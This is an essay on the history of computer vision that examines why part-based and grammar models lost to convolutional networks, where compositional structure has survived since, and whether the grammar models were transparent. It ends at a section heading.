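The hardware lottery is a good explanation of why networks succeeded in 2012 and not in 1992, but a weaker one of why part-based detectors lost. The DPM can run as a convolutional network, so it suited the new hardware well. Nor was it short of computing time, since one model trained in a few hours.

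Hardware may have mattered more for generative grammars. A program that parses an And-Or graph revises its candidates in a different order for every image, and GPUs handle such irregular work poorly. More suitable chips might have made these parsers faster, but finding the best parse would still have been NP-hard. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

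Software later added to the networks' advantage. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes how programs for GPUs and similar chips came to rely on a small set of routines, each tuned for one common operation on large, dense arrays of numbers. A researcher whose model needs a different operation must either write a new routine or build the operation from existing ones. Barham and Isard ran into this problem with capsule networks, which try to represent parts and wholes explicitly. Their best-performing version used standard operations, and it copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than the calculation required. Tools that generate new routines automatically were not yet good enough. In one test on an ordinary convolution, such a tool searched for an hour, and the routine it produced still ran at only an eighth of full speed.

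Software support for convolution came too late to have decided the contest on PASCAL. In 2012, AlexNet's builders had to write their own GPU code for it. The software better explains why compositional models were hard to revive afterward, though that explanation will look weak too if compilers make unusual models fast and researchers still ignore those models. Researchers also have some influence over their tools. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a reply of sorts to Hooker, recommends that they develop algorithms for promising hardware before it is widely available, which would also create a market for it.

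### Fashion changed direction

If fashion alone had decided the outcome, networks would have lost. Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* quotes Geoffrey Hinton as recalling that interest in networks died in the 1990s because other methods were easier for novices and did as well or better on many problems. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), most machine-learning researchers considered deep networks computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. In 2012 LeCun complained that reviewers for CVPR, the leading vision conference, were rejecting papers on networks.

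LeCun was on the winning side, so he is not the best witness to how unfairly he was treated, and his reviewers may simply have been careless. *Analysis of Reviews for CVPR 2012* (Khosla, Hoiem and Belongie) reports that many researchers, whatever their subject, had been unhappy with the quality of reviews at the previous year's conference. But a vision researcher from the other side also told CVPR Daily of hearing as a doctoral student that neural networks did not work and were best left alone. The researcher said that the networks arrived in 2012 like "a major tsunami" and that people like them were suddenly "the dinosaurs". Entries to the ImageNet contest are consistent with these memories. By Dotan and Milli's account, nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, one team did in 2012, and by 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks.

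A benchmark overcame the prejudice against deep networks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says that it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without ImageNet. Argument alone seems unlikely to have persuaded reviewers who disliked networks.

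*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) places this reversal within a longer rivalry between symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit concepts and rules, and "connectionist" AI, which learns with neural networks. By its account, the symbolic camp long mocked and ostracised the connectionists, who returned when massive data and computing power let them revive the adaptive machines of the 1940s and 1950s. The paper draws on 106,278 publications on connectionist topics and 65,522 on symbolic ones, and plots how the ratio between the two groups' cited publications changed over the decades.

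Such a plot can show when influence shifted, but not why. Their explanation would be weaker if the swing back to networks had begun well before the data and computing power arrived. The two camps also don't match the contest in vision well. Neither of their searches included grammars, part-based models or SVMs, so both collections would mostly leave out the DPM. The DPM learned its filters from data, and Mumford's grammars were probabilistic. The account of symbolic AI losing to neural networks fits Brooks's ACRONYM much better than the models that lost on PASCAL.

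After 2012, fashion turned in favor of neural networks. Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu later complained that it had become hard to publish vision research that did not involve them. Yuille's group had built grammar models, so he was not neutral, but Koch and Peterson give a reason to believe him. When a paper needs a record score, the safest career choice is to make a small improvement to the current best method.

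This pressure probably affected which experiments people ran after R-CNN. For example, few people had much to gain from testing whether labelled parts would help a detector with learned features, though the question was still open. The pressure cannot explain R-CNN's own results, which came when networks were still new to detection.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general moral from such episodes in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but that the gains level off. Methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning, eventually overtake these systems. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, where he lists edges, generalised cylinders and SIFT features among the ideas that deep networks made obsolete.

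The detection experiments support much of Sutton's argument. Detectors built on HOG levelled off, and explicit parts helped much less once the features were learned, as Sutton would predict. But he chose his four examples with hindsight, and he does not count the cases where built-in knowledge remained an advantage. A model whose built-in structure kept helping as data and computing power grew would be strong evidence against him.

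Rodney Brooks, who had built ACRONYM from generalised cylinders decades earlier, replied within days. He pointed out that convolution itself encodes human knowledge, since people designed it so that a network would not have to learn to recognise a cat separately on the left and right of a picture. People also choose the architecture and label the training images, so Brooks argued that human ingenuity was still needed, but in other parts of the work. Faster R-CNN partly supports both sides, since it learned even to propose regions but kept convolution.

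Machine-learning researcher Max Welling replied to Sutton that the right approach depends on the data. Learning works better where examples are plentiful, he argued, but a system that has few examples, or that must handle situations unlike its training set, needs a model of how the world works. Hooker treats their disagreement as unresolved, and notes that a large investment in specialised chips makes sense only if Sutton is right.

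Song-Chun Zhu's experience shows how much depended on timing. He saw the value of large datasets early, and his institute built one of parsed images. But he told Mumford that big data "exploded" just as he turned away from it. Zhu still argues for "small data, big task", meaning that a system should learn from few examples and then handle many different problems, as people do.

Zhu's collection was also expensive to make, because people had to parse every image by hand. ImageNet needed only the name of an object for each picture, and Koch and Peterson note that it was one of the first major projects to buy such labels from online workers. The same budget buys far fewer parses than object names, so it is hard to say what a contest with "the same data" would have been.

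### Other contests

Part-based detectors that kept HOG would still have lost to R-CNN, even with the same photographs and computing power. More data hardly helped them, and more computing power could not restore the information that HOG discarded. A part-based model with learned features would have done much better, but it would also have been a convolutional network with parts attached. The version that Wan and colleagues trained did about as well as an R-CNN with similar layers.

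Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested a version of the question of whether a different benchmark would have produced a different winner. They built an image collection the same size as the ImageNet contest's, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each, and made it as different as they could in other ways. The categories do not overlap with ImageNet's. The images come from the web, and a program assigned their labels by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, so many labels are wrong. They then trained nine well-known networks on it from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, and allowed each the same amount of tuning.

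The nine networks ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were much lower, about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85%, but each network improved on its predecessors by about the same amount. The researchers conclude that only scale and diversity may have made ImageNet special as a benchmark. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above scores, takes the opposite view of benchmarks in general and cites evidence that the winner often depends on the choice of test set. That is a serious worry when two methods are a point apart, but much less so for R-CNN, which led the DPM by about 20 points on two editions of PASCAL.

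All nine models in the ImageNot experiment were neural networks, so it shows only indirectly how a grammar would have done. It also kept the number of images fixed, and that number is what mattered most for networks. LeCun (2008) reports in his slides *Deep Learning* that a convolutional network trained only on labelled examples classified just 20% of images correctly on Caltech-101, a popular benchmark of 101 object categories, with 30 training images per category. On NORB, a larger collection of photographs of toys, the network's error rate was 6.0%, against 11.6% for an SVM. On a bigger and harder version of NORB, the network's error rate was 7.8% and the SVM's was 43.3%.

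A benchmark with 30 labelled images per category and no outside data would probably have kept part-based models competitive for some years, since the face detector with labelled parts had done well under similar conditions. But the ban on outside data would have looked artificial once anyone showed that features learned from one image collection work on another. The R-CNN paper showed this, and someone would very likely have tried it even if PASCAL had forbidden outside data.

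A contest that scored the whole parse would have been more favourable to grammars. R-CNN could not have entered, because it reported only boxes, not parts. The 2011 person grammar might still have had a disappointing score, because it sometimes got the box right but misjudged which parts of the person were hidden. Such a contest would also have needed thousands of test images with labelled parts, and networks could have learned from labelled parts too.

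### Changing sides

Ross Girshick worked on the DPM and the person grammar before he helped build R-CNN. He knew how to get the most out of a DPM and had a reputation invested in it, and he and his colleagues reused some of its techniques in R-CNN. Yuille also worked on networks, including some that divide an image into labelled regions, while objecting to the fashion for them. Their work on networks is good evidence that networks did not win merely because outsiders with different tastes or more money pushed part-based models aside.

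Girshick's switch to deep networks is stronger evidence that the networks scored better than that explicit parts were a bad idea. A researcher whose field ranks work by benchmark scores has to use the method that scores higher, whatever they think of parts. Girshick later tested parts with learned features and found a small gain.

His change of direction is even weaker evidence of whether readability was worth having. The discriminative wing had judged models by accuracy from the start, so a more accurate detector without parts was progress by its own standard. Zhu wanted a parse that explained every pixel, so R-CNN's lead on PASCAL gave him much less reason to switch.

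## Where has compositional structure survived since?

By 2015 learned features had won, but it was unclear whether explicit structure could still improve on them. In a DPM that used AlexNet's features, the parts had added only about a point. Researchers then tried other kinds of structure on other tasks, with very uneven results.

### Added, then dropped

Semantic segmentation means giving every pixel of an image a category label, such as cow or grass. Convolutional networks do this crudely, because pooling loses exact positions. The output shows roughly where the cow is but blurs its outline. *DeepLab* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2016), a project that included Alan Yuille, sharpened the outline with a conditional random field, a model that scores all the labels in an image together. It looks for the labelling x with the lowest energy,

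E(x) = Σᵢ −log P(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ θ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

P(xᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to label xᵢ at pixel i, so the first sum penalises labels that the network considers unlikely. The second sum covers every pair of pixels. The penalty θ is zero if both have the same label, and otherwise

θ = w₁ exp(−‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² / 2σ₁² − ‖Iᵢ − Iⱼ‖² / 2σ₂²) + w₂ exp(−‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² / 2σ₃²),

where p is a pixel's position, I is its colour, and the w's and σ's are constants. Two adjacent brown pixels on a cow's flank pay a high price for having different labels, while a brown pixel and a green one beside it pay less. These links resemble the relations in Zhu and Mumford's clocks, except that they connect pixels instead of parts.

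The random field helped every network, but it helped the better ones less. The scores below are for PASCAL VOC 2012 and measure the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area the two cover together, averaged over the categories.

| DeepLab network | Alone | With random field | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, first version | 62.3 | 67.6 | 5.4 |
| VGG-16, better training | 65.8 | 69.8 | 4.1 |
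| VGG-16, several scales at once | 69.0 | 71.6 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-101, all improvements | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |

VGG-16 has 16 layers of weights and ResNet-101 has 101. Near object edges, where the random field was supposed to help, ResNet-101 alone was about as accurate as VGG-16 with the field.

The next version had no random field and scored 85.7 on the test set, up from 79.7 for the version with one. In *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017) credit the gain mainly to a better way of combining scales and to fine-tuning the steps that normalise each layer's output. Ordinary training choices now mattered more than the field. Training on crops 321 pixels wide instead of 513 lowered the new network's score by almost 9 points, more than the field had ever added. A random field might still have improved the new network slightly, but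 there was little reason to add one.

Human pose estimation, which means locating joints such as elbows and wrists, followed the same pattern. Bodies suit part-based models well, and early networks needed that structure. The network in *Learning Human Pose Estimation Features with Convolutional Networks* (2013) looked at patches covering about 5% of the image, so it could place a wrist far from any arm. The paper attributed these errors to the small patches and limited training data, and added a chain linking face to shoulder to elbow to wrist.

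Tompson, Jain and colleagues (2014), in *Joint Training of a Convolutional Network and a Graphical Model*, linked every joint to every other and learned the links. Their network produces a heat map for each joint, which shows how likely the joint is to be at each position. A second stage then corrects the map for joint A using all the joints v:

p̄(A) = (1/Z) Π over v of [ p(A|v) ∗ p(v) + b(v→A) ].

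Here p(v) is the heat map for joint v, and p(A|v) describes where A usually lies relative to v. The convolution, written ∗, combines the two into a map of where A should be, given v. The constant b keeps one undetected joint from cancelling the evidence from the others, and Z is a normalising constant that the working version omits. A false face detection far from any shoulder gets a low value from the shoulder's map, which removes it.

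On FLIC, a set of film stills, this second stage raised detection rates by 8 to 12% when the scoring tolerated fairly large errors, and training both stages together added another 4 to 5%. The second stage helped little under strict scoring, because it removed large errors without refining estimates that were already close. *Articulated Pose Estimation by a Graphical Model with Image Dependent Pairwise Relations* (Chen and Yuille, 2014) made the links between joints depend on the image. Its network used the patch around a joint both to identify the joint and to predict where the neighbouring joints were.

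Two years later, Newell, Yang and Deng (2016) dropped the links in *Stacked Hourglass Networks for Human Pose Estimation*, which used no explicit model of the body. Their network shrinks its feature maps to 4 by 4 cells, where a small filter can compare features across the whole body, and then enlarges them again. It does this eight times, and after each pass it predicts all the joints, then revises those predictions in the next. It placed 99.0% of elbows and 97.0% of wrists in FLIC within one-fifth of the torso's size from their correct positions, compared with 95.3% and 92.4% for Chen and Yuille's model. The sequence of networks in *Convolutional Pose Machines* (Wei and colleagues, 2016) also learned the spatial relations implicitly.

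The two systems on FLIC differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the links. But FLIC still had only about 4,000 training images, so a shortage of data was probably not the main reason a body model had been needed. Seeing the whole person seems to have mattered more.

Current systems have even less structure. *ViTPose* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a plain transformer, a network in which each image patch can use information from every other, with no components designed for bodies. It reached an AP of 80.9 for keypoints (joints and facial landmarks) on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Replacing the layers that turn features into keypoints with a much simpler version lowered a convolutional network's AP by almost 19 points, but the transformer's by only 0.3. The best models now score about 81 to 82 on COCO, according to *SDPose* (2025).

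In *Sapiens2*, Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers with up to 5 billion parameters on a billion images of people, without building in any knowledge of the body. People still named the body's parts for fine-tuning, which used 308 labelled keypoints, 243 of them on the face, and 29 segmentation classes. Here the named parts have moved from the model into its training labels and output.

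### Parse trees that never formed

Geoffrey Hinton helped build AlexNet, but he also wanted networks to parse images into wholes and parts. In 2017 he, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst published CapsNet, a network made of capsules. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector, uᵢ. Its length is meant to be the probability that a certain part is present, and its direction is meant to describe the part's position, size and so on. Each capsule predicts what every capsule in the layer above should output:

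ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ,

where Wᵢⱼ is a learned matrix. A nose and a mouth might predict the same face, in the same place. The program adds up the predictions for each higher capsule, gives more weight to those that agree with the total, and repeats this a few times. The weights from each lower capsule add up to 1, so supporting one whole means withdrawing support from others. The largest weights should then form a parse tree for the image.

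The original CapsNet did very well on handwritten digits with relatively few parameters, but it never worked on ImageNet. Many researchers tried to scale it up. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best capsule network had reached 60.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90 to 91% for the best transformers and convolutional networks.

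Researchers trained 121 versions of CapsNet on digits and small photographs to see whether parse trees formed. In one test, they trained ten networks, each with five layers of capsules, to 99.2% accuracy on digits. The connections from capsules in the second and third layers were almost the same for every image, although parsing should have produced different connections for different images. Each of these capsules effectively had fewer than two options among the 16 capsules above it. Stretching or rotating a digit also changed the length of a capsule's output, when it should have changed only the direction.

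In the fourth layer, 63% of capsules were also dead, meaning their output stayed near zero for every image. In another experiment the figure was 84%. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced this to the training equations. The correction to a capsule's weights shrinks with its output, and the correction to its output shrinks with its weights, so a capsule with both near zero cannot recover. Replacing the routing with equal, fixed weights made the networks more accurate.

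Transformers also weight one vector's influence on another, but they normalise each receiving unit's weights across the senders, the reverse of what capsules do. This avoids the problem and needs less computation. Better software would therefore not have been enough to save capsules, although they did run badly on standard software. The study covers the original routing method and probably its close relatives, but some later capsule designs are quite different.

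CapsNet's training rewarded identifying the correct digit and reconstructing the image well. The network could do both without a parse tree, and the training did not penalise it for lacking one.

### Half-hidden cars

Yuille's group had more success when it used compositional structure for a specific job, recognizing partly hidden objects. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps a network's convolutional layers and replaces the final classifier with a model of parts. The parts come from clustering the network's features. One cluster might respond to the top of a bicycle wheel, and another to the side of a school bus. For each category, the model has four layouts, roughly one per viewpoint, which give the probability of finding each part at each position. A separate set of probabilities describes occluders, the things that might be in the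 way. At every position, the model compares how well the object and an occluder explain the features, so a lamp post in front of a car doesn't count as evidence against the car.

Kortylewski and colleagues describe the result as a simple two-layer And-Or graph, in which parts combine into a view and the category is a choice between views. Unlike the 2011 person grammar, it needed no rules written for a particular category.

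The first test produced the clearest success for explicit parts since R-CNN. The models were trained on fully visible vehicles and tested on images in which parts of the vehicles were covered. A standard network, ResNeXt, averaged 83.4% accuracy, and its compositional version averaged 94.1%. Both scored 99.7% with no occlusion. When other objects hid 60 to 80% of the vehicle, ResNeXt scored 55.9% and the compositional version 83.3%.

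A second test used photographs from COCO in which something really was in front of the vehicle, and varied the training images:

| Training images | ResNeXt | Compositional version |
|---|---|---|
| Visible vehicles from PASCAL3D+ | 87.7 | 93.5 |
| Visible vehicles from COCO | 88.5 | 94.8 |
| COCO vehicles, some with pasted occluders | 94.1 | 95.0 |

For ResNeXt, the gap fell from 6.3 points to 0.9 once training included artificial occlusion. Even 0.9 may overstate the difference, because the scores average four levels of occlusion equally and the hardest level has only 73 pictures. The two models scored 89.0% and 91.8% at that level, a difference of two pictures that accounts for most of the 0.9 points. Training with artificial occlusion thus gave ResNeXt nearly all the benefit of explicit parts, although Kortylewski and colleagues say that such training has only limited benefits. For the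 older VGG-16, a gap of about 3 points remained.

The method also had trouble with more varied objects. With 100 ImageNet categories, the compositional network averaged 49.7%, and a ResNeXt trained on images with patches blanked out averaged 46.5%. The compositional network was worse on fully visible objects (94.2% against 97.1%). Both did poorly at the heaviest occlusion, at 16.0% and 10.5%.

These comparisons used networks designed between 2014 and 2017, so they don't show whether the advantage holds against models of 2025 and 2026. It has probably shrunk a lot, because large training collections contain many partly hidden objects, and Khirodkar and colleagues deliberately balanced theirs for occlusion. The advantage could persist for kinds of occlusion missing from the training data, but it's hard to know which kinds are missing from a billion images. A useful test would compare a current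 model with and without Kortylewski's model of parts on top, using the same vehicles and covers.

### Strange alphabets

Grammars were also supposed to learn from few examples. Omniglot, a dataset built to test this kind of learning, has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In the best-known test, a program gets one example of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and must match new drawings to them.

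Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, who made the collection, also built a model for it called Bayesian Program Learning. The model represents a character as a small program for moving a pen. Simple movements make up strokes, and relations specify where one stroke starts relative to another. To classify a new drawing, the model infers a likely program for each example and scores how well that program would account for the drawing. It can also draw new versions of a character or invent new characters.

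Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) reported in *OmniPrint* that recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot, and they offered a harder replacement. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) had judged in their progress report, *The Omniglot challenge*, that the field was still far from humanlike learning. Both groups had an interest in their conclusions, and they were also partly describing different tests. Most researchers drew the 20 characters for each test from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), deep networks had not matched people on characters from the same alphabet unless they used heavy data augmentation, meaning many altered copies of the training images.

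Lake and colleagues also reported less progress on the other four Omniglot tasks, which include generating new examples and parsing a character into strokes. A classifier can match characters without representing how they were drawn, so a high score on the matching test is weak evidence that it represents this. Explicit structure therefore kept its advantage longer on the tasks that require it.

A similar model, the recursive cortical network from the company Vicarious, read text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. It represents a letter as a hierarchy of contour pieces, with sideways links that keep the contour continuous, and it learned from far fewer examples than ordinary networks needed. Li, Song and Wu (2017) point out in *AOGNets* that it used the And-Or framework, in which they saw great potential. They also note that program-learning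 models such as Lake's had not done well on large-scale classification or detection. Letters, like Jin and Geman's licence plates, suit compositional models unusually well.

These models are hard to compare fairly with the general models of 2026. A current model may need only one example of a new character, but it has already trained on a huge amount of text and images, probably including many of Omniglot's alphabets. It may be the better choice for reading the characters, but it doesn't refute the claim that strokes and relations let a system learn from little data overall.

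### Grammar as wiring

Li and colleagues used an And-Or grammar to design the network itself. Each layer outputs many feature maps, called channels. Their AOGNets divide the channels into groups, for example four, and treat them as a sentence of four words. The grammar lists every way of splitting the sentence into shorter phrases. A terminal node processes one phrase directly, an And-node joins the outputs for two neighbouring phrases, and an Or-node combines the alternative ways of building the same phrase. Four words produce 30 nodes, which pruning reduces to 21.

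AOGNets performed well for their time. On ImageNet, one with 40 million parameters had an error rate of 19.8%, compared with 20.4% for a ResNeXt with 84 million. When used as the base of a detector, the largest AOGNet scored an AP of 42.5 on COCO, compared with 42.2 for a larger ResNeXt.

This is a success for grammar as an engineering tool, but not as a way to parse images. The grammar's words are groups of channels, so no node stands for a wheel or a head. The Or-nodes add up all their alternatives instead of choosing one, and the same wiring runs for every picture. Li and colleagues report that the last layer contained more distinct detectors for recognisable concepts than those of rival networks, but they measured this after training, and the grammar doesn't specify what any detector represents. Automated network design has continued the idea of generating architectures from rules, for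 example in *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (2022).

### Objects and programs

Object-centric learning is a more recent attempt to give a network explicit units. It usually uses a set of vectors called slots, which compete to represent parts of the image, ideally until each represents a single object. The network is trained to reconstruct the image or its features from the slots, without object labels. Supporters hoped this would help networks learn from fewer examples and cope with new combinations, much as Zhu and Mumford had hoped grammars would.

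*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu et al., 2025) compared slot methods with general segmentation models, which outline any object without naming it. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects each, the best slot method scored 29.9 for how well its outlines matched the objects. The segmentation models HQES and Segment Anything scored 63.8 and 69.7, although only the slot method had trained on such scenes.

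The comparison was also unequal because the segmentation models learned from images with outlined objects and the slot methods did not. HQES needed only about 151,000 images, though, which is few enough to label in practice. Slot methods are now hard to justify for simply dividing an image into objects, but they remain interesting as a theory of how a system could discover objects without labels.

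Separate objects were still useful once a segmentation model had found them. Rubinstein and colleagues cut out each object and classified it alone, which removed misleading backgrounds. On one set of pictures with unusual backgrounds, this gave 78.5% accuracy with outlines from the segmentation model HQES and 71.5% with outlines from the slot method. These figures show what is possible more than what a working system would achieve, because the object that the label refers to must first be selected, and one of the study's two ways of selecting it uses the correct label. They also found little evidence for the wider claim that object-centric methods learn from fewer examples.

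Visual programs put the compositional structure further from the pixels. In VisProg (2022), by Tanmay Gupta and Aniruddha Kembhavi, and ViperGPT (2023), by Dídac Surís, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick, a language model writes a short program to answer a question about a picture. For "Is the mug to the left of the laptop?", the program might use a detector to find the mug and then the laptop, and compare their horizontal positions. These steps serve as a parse, but nobody has to write a grammar in advance, and the language model can write a different program for every question.

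If the answer is wrong, a person can check whether the program compared the wrong things or the detector missed the mug. The detector itself has no comparable steps to check. General models that accept images can now answer many such questions without writing a program. A program is still useful when the steps need exact counting or measurement, or when someone wants to inspect them.

### When structure lasted

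Explicit structure helped most when it supplied something that the network or its training data lacked. Early pose networks couldn't process the whole body at once, and ResNeXt was trained on fully visible vehicles. The advantage disappeared once the gap was filled, which was often easy. For example, pasting objects over the training images took far less ingenuity than designing a model of parts.

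Structure also lasted longer when it was checked directly. Keypoints have survived ten years of changes in architecture because people label them and benchmarks score them. Capsules and slots had to learn their parts from training that rewarded the right ones only indirectly. Kortylewski's model did learn recognisable parts without part labels, but it clustered features that already worked, and its layouts gave each part a definite role.

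Compositional structure has survived better at the boundary between two systems than inside a network. Outlines, keypoints and programs can stay the same when the networks on either side are replaced with better ones. The random field and the capsules were tied to particular networks and were worth including only if they improved those networks.

It is less clear whether built-in structure is still needed for combining familiar things in new ways. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, 2024) surveys two routes to this ability. One is building suitable constraints into the architecture, and the other is metalearning, which means training a network on so many related tasks that it acquires the ability itself. The paper presents evidence that training a large language model can work like metalearning. If that is also true for vision, it would remove one of the strongest practical arguments for grammars,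 though it would not provide a readable parse. Strong evidence against this would be a model with explicit parts that kept its lead on new combinations as ordinary networks were trained on more data, but the occlusion experiments did not find such a model.

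## Were the grammar models transparent?

The history of grammar models is a lesson about interpretability only if the models that lost were transparent, and transparency can mean at least three things. A model has readable structure if one can draw its parse, with each part in its place. It has meaningful parts if each part matches something people can name, such as a head or a wheel. It gives a faithful explanation if the parse shows why the model produced the score it did. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a detector's parse might correctly show that part 3 added 0.9 to the score, even though nobody knows what part 3 detects.

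All the part-based detectors had readable structure. Whether a detector also had the other two properties depended on where its parts came from and how it combined them.

### Parts without names

The DPM's parts were latent, and no step in its training referred to anatomy. According to *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts*, most DPM-based models count any image patch as a part if it helps to distinguish the category. When Girshick and his two coauthors presented their person grammar in 2011, they wrote that automatic learning had left the "semantic interpretation unclear" in the earlier mixture model. All three had helped build that model, but they could say only that its three components for people seemed to differ in how much of the body was visible.

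Their grammar was easier to read because they wrote its rules by hand, but most of its parts were not anatomical either. They started from six slices of a whole-person filter. The top slice is square and covers roughly the head and shoulders. The other five are horizontal strips of a person, which they numbered instead of naming.

A filter correctly labeled "head" may still respond to little of the head itself. HOG features record edges, and many of the clearest edges around a head lie on its outline, where it meets the background. A filter with large weights for a curve with a slope on each side will respond to a face or the back of a head, but also to a round lamp above a sloping roof. HOG inversion had already shown that a patch of water could have much the same features as a car. The filter may also give weight to cells outside the head. If people in the training pictures often stand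 in front of shelves, the edges of the shelves help the model distinguish people from background, so training can give those edges weight too.

Accuracy does not show that a model has found the parts people would name. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) points out that the pieces of an object keep such regular positions that an algorithm can divide it in many arbitrary ways and recognise it about equally well. The rigid templates of Divvala and colleagues support this, since they came close to the original DPM's accuracy without any movable parts.

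### Parts with labels

In some models, the parts came from human annotations. Poselets are templates for fragments of a body in a particular pose, such as a face with one shoulder turned towards the camera. Their builders trained them on detailed labels of pose and visibility, so we know what each was supposed to find, even if no single word describes it. In Zhu and Mumford's And-Or graphs, the people who parsed the training images named the parts.

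Labels make parts more meaningful, but they don't guarantee that a filter detects the part it is named after. They determine which image patches count as heads in training, and a filter trained on those patches may still rely on collars to detect heads.

A part-based detector could use meaningful parts without losing accuracy. In *Object Detection Using Strongly-Supervised Deformable Part Models* (2012), Azizpour and Laptev used hand-labelled parts to initialise a DPM, choose its structure and handle occlusion. They report significant improvements over the ordinary DPM and poselets, and the method also worked when only some of the training objects had labelled parts. The DPM's developers had avoided such labels partly because badly chosen parts could make training worse. Their concern was reasonable, but avoiding labels left the most influential part-based detector with parts whose meaning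 nobody had specified.

### An exact sum

Faithful explanation is where these models did best. A derivation's score is the sum of its rule scores and filter responses, and each filter response is itself a sum over the cells that the filter covers:

F · φ = Σ over cells c of F꜀ · φ꜀.

One can therefore trace the score exactly, down to a single edge direction in a single cell, whether or not the filter means anything. In the earlier example of a person behind a table, the score of 2.7 consisted of 1.0 from the root, 1.0 from the head after the penalty for shifting, and 0.7 from the occluder after the rule score. One can also calculate that without the occluder the score would fall by only 0.4, to 2.3, because the program would switch to the rule for a visible lower body.

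Such an explanation can describe the calculation correctly and still be wrong about the picture. When the person grammar failed to detect occlusion properly, as it sometimes did, the parse correctly showed how the program had reached its score but was wrong about what was hidden. Small contributions to the score are also easy to overinterpret. Other researchers had found that low scores in individual cells of a HOG template reliably revealed occlusion in the INRIA pedestrian pictures, but Girshick and colleagues report that this did not hold for people in PASCAL.

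The exact sum also did not always cover the whole system. The grammar's best result also used other detections in the picture as context, a step that the derivation does not include. In And-Or graphs with many relations, the energy of a parse is still a sum of terms, but the search is approximate, so the program may have reported one parse only because it never tried a better one.

### Looking inside the networks

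A convolutional network has no parse to draw, so researchers looked for meaning in its units, the individual filters of a layer. Girshick and colleagues treated single units in R-CNN's last convolutional layer as detectors. They ran each one on about 10 million image regions and displayed the 16 with the strongest responses. One unit responded to people and another to text, but a third responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. The researchers concluded that the network combines a few features tuned to particular categories with a code for shape, texture, colour and material that is spread over many units. The paper shows only six of the 256 units, and the top 16 regions out of 10 million are weak evidence of how a unit usually behaves.

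In neuroscience, a grandmother cell is a cell that responds only to one very specific thing, such as your grandmother's face. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) examines whether neural networks contain such units. The alternative is a distributed code, in which features reveal a lot as a group but little individually.

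Zhou and colleagues found many units that seemed closer to the grandmother cell. They trained a network with AlexNet's design to recognise 205 types of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any object labels. Crowd workers looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, named the common theme and marked the exceptions. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three-quarters of the images fitted the theme. In the last convolutional layer, six units responded to different kinds of lamp, nine to people and 15 to buildings. Objects are the parts of a scene, so the network had learned something like a list of parts without being given one. But 115 of the 256 units in that layer did not detect objects.

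To test what the network's decisions depended on, the researchers also deleted objects from a photograph one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the network's score for the correct scene. They stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The simplified picture still contained the bed in 87% of bedrooms and paintings in 81% of art galleries. This is good evidence that the network used objects to recognise scenes, although it does not show which units were responsible.

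Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for meaning. For each unit, their program marks the image positions where its response is in the top 0.5%. It then compares the marked area M with the area L that people have outlined for each of about 1,200 concepts:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|,

where the sums run over the images. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this overlap exceeds 0.04, whereas PASCAL requires 0.5 for a box. The difference is partly due to the method. A unit that marks 0.5% of positions cannot cover a concept that fills 5% of them, and would score only 0.1 even if every mark were correct. But such a low threshold also admits some poor matches. As a check, the researchers showed people the units of a scene network. Raters agreed with earlier human descriptions of 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, and they accepted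 the program's label for 71% of those 194.

A second experiment asked whether single units are special at all. Let f(x) be a layer's list of responses to image x, and let g be the rest of the network. One can mix the units with a random rotation Q and undo the mixing in the next step:

g(f(x)) = g(Qᵀ Q f(x)).

The rotated network gives the same outputs, but its units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. So training does align some concepts with single units, and the matches are not just an artifact of the method. Accuracy does not depend on this alignment. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each layer's responses during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of matched concepts. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found meaningful units in most networks, but interpretability varied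 widely with architecture and training data.

### Do the units amount to parts?

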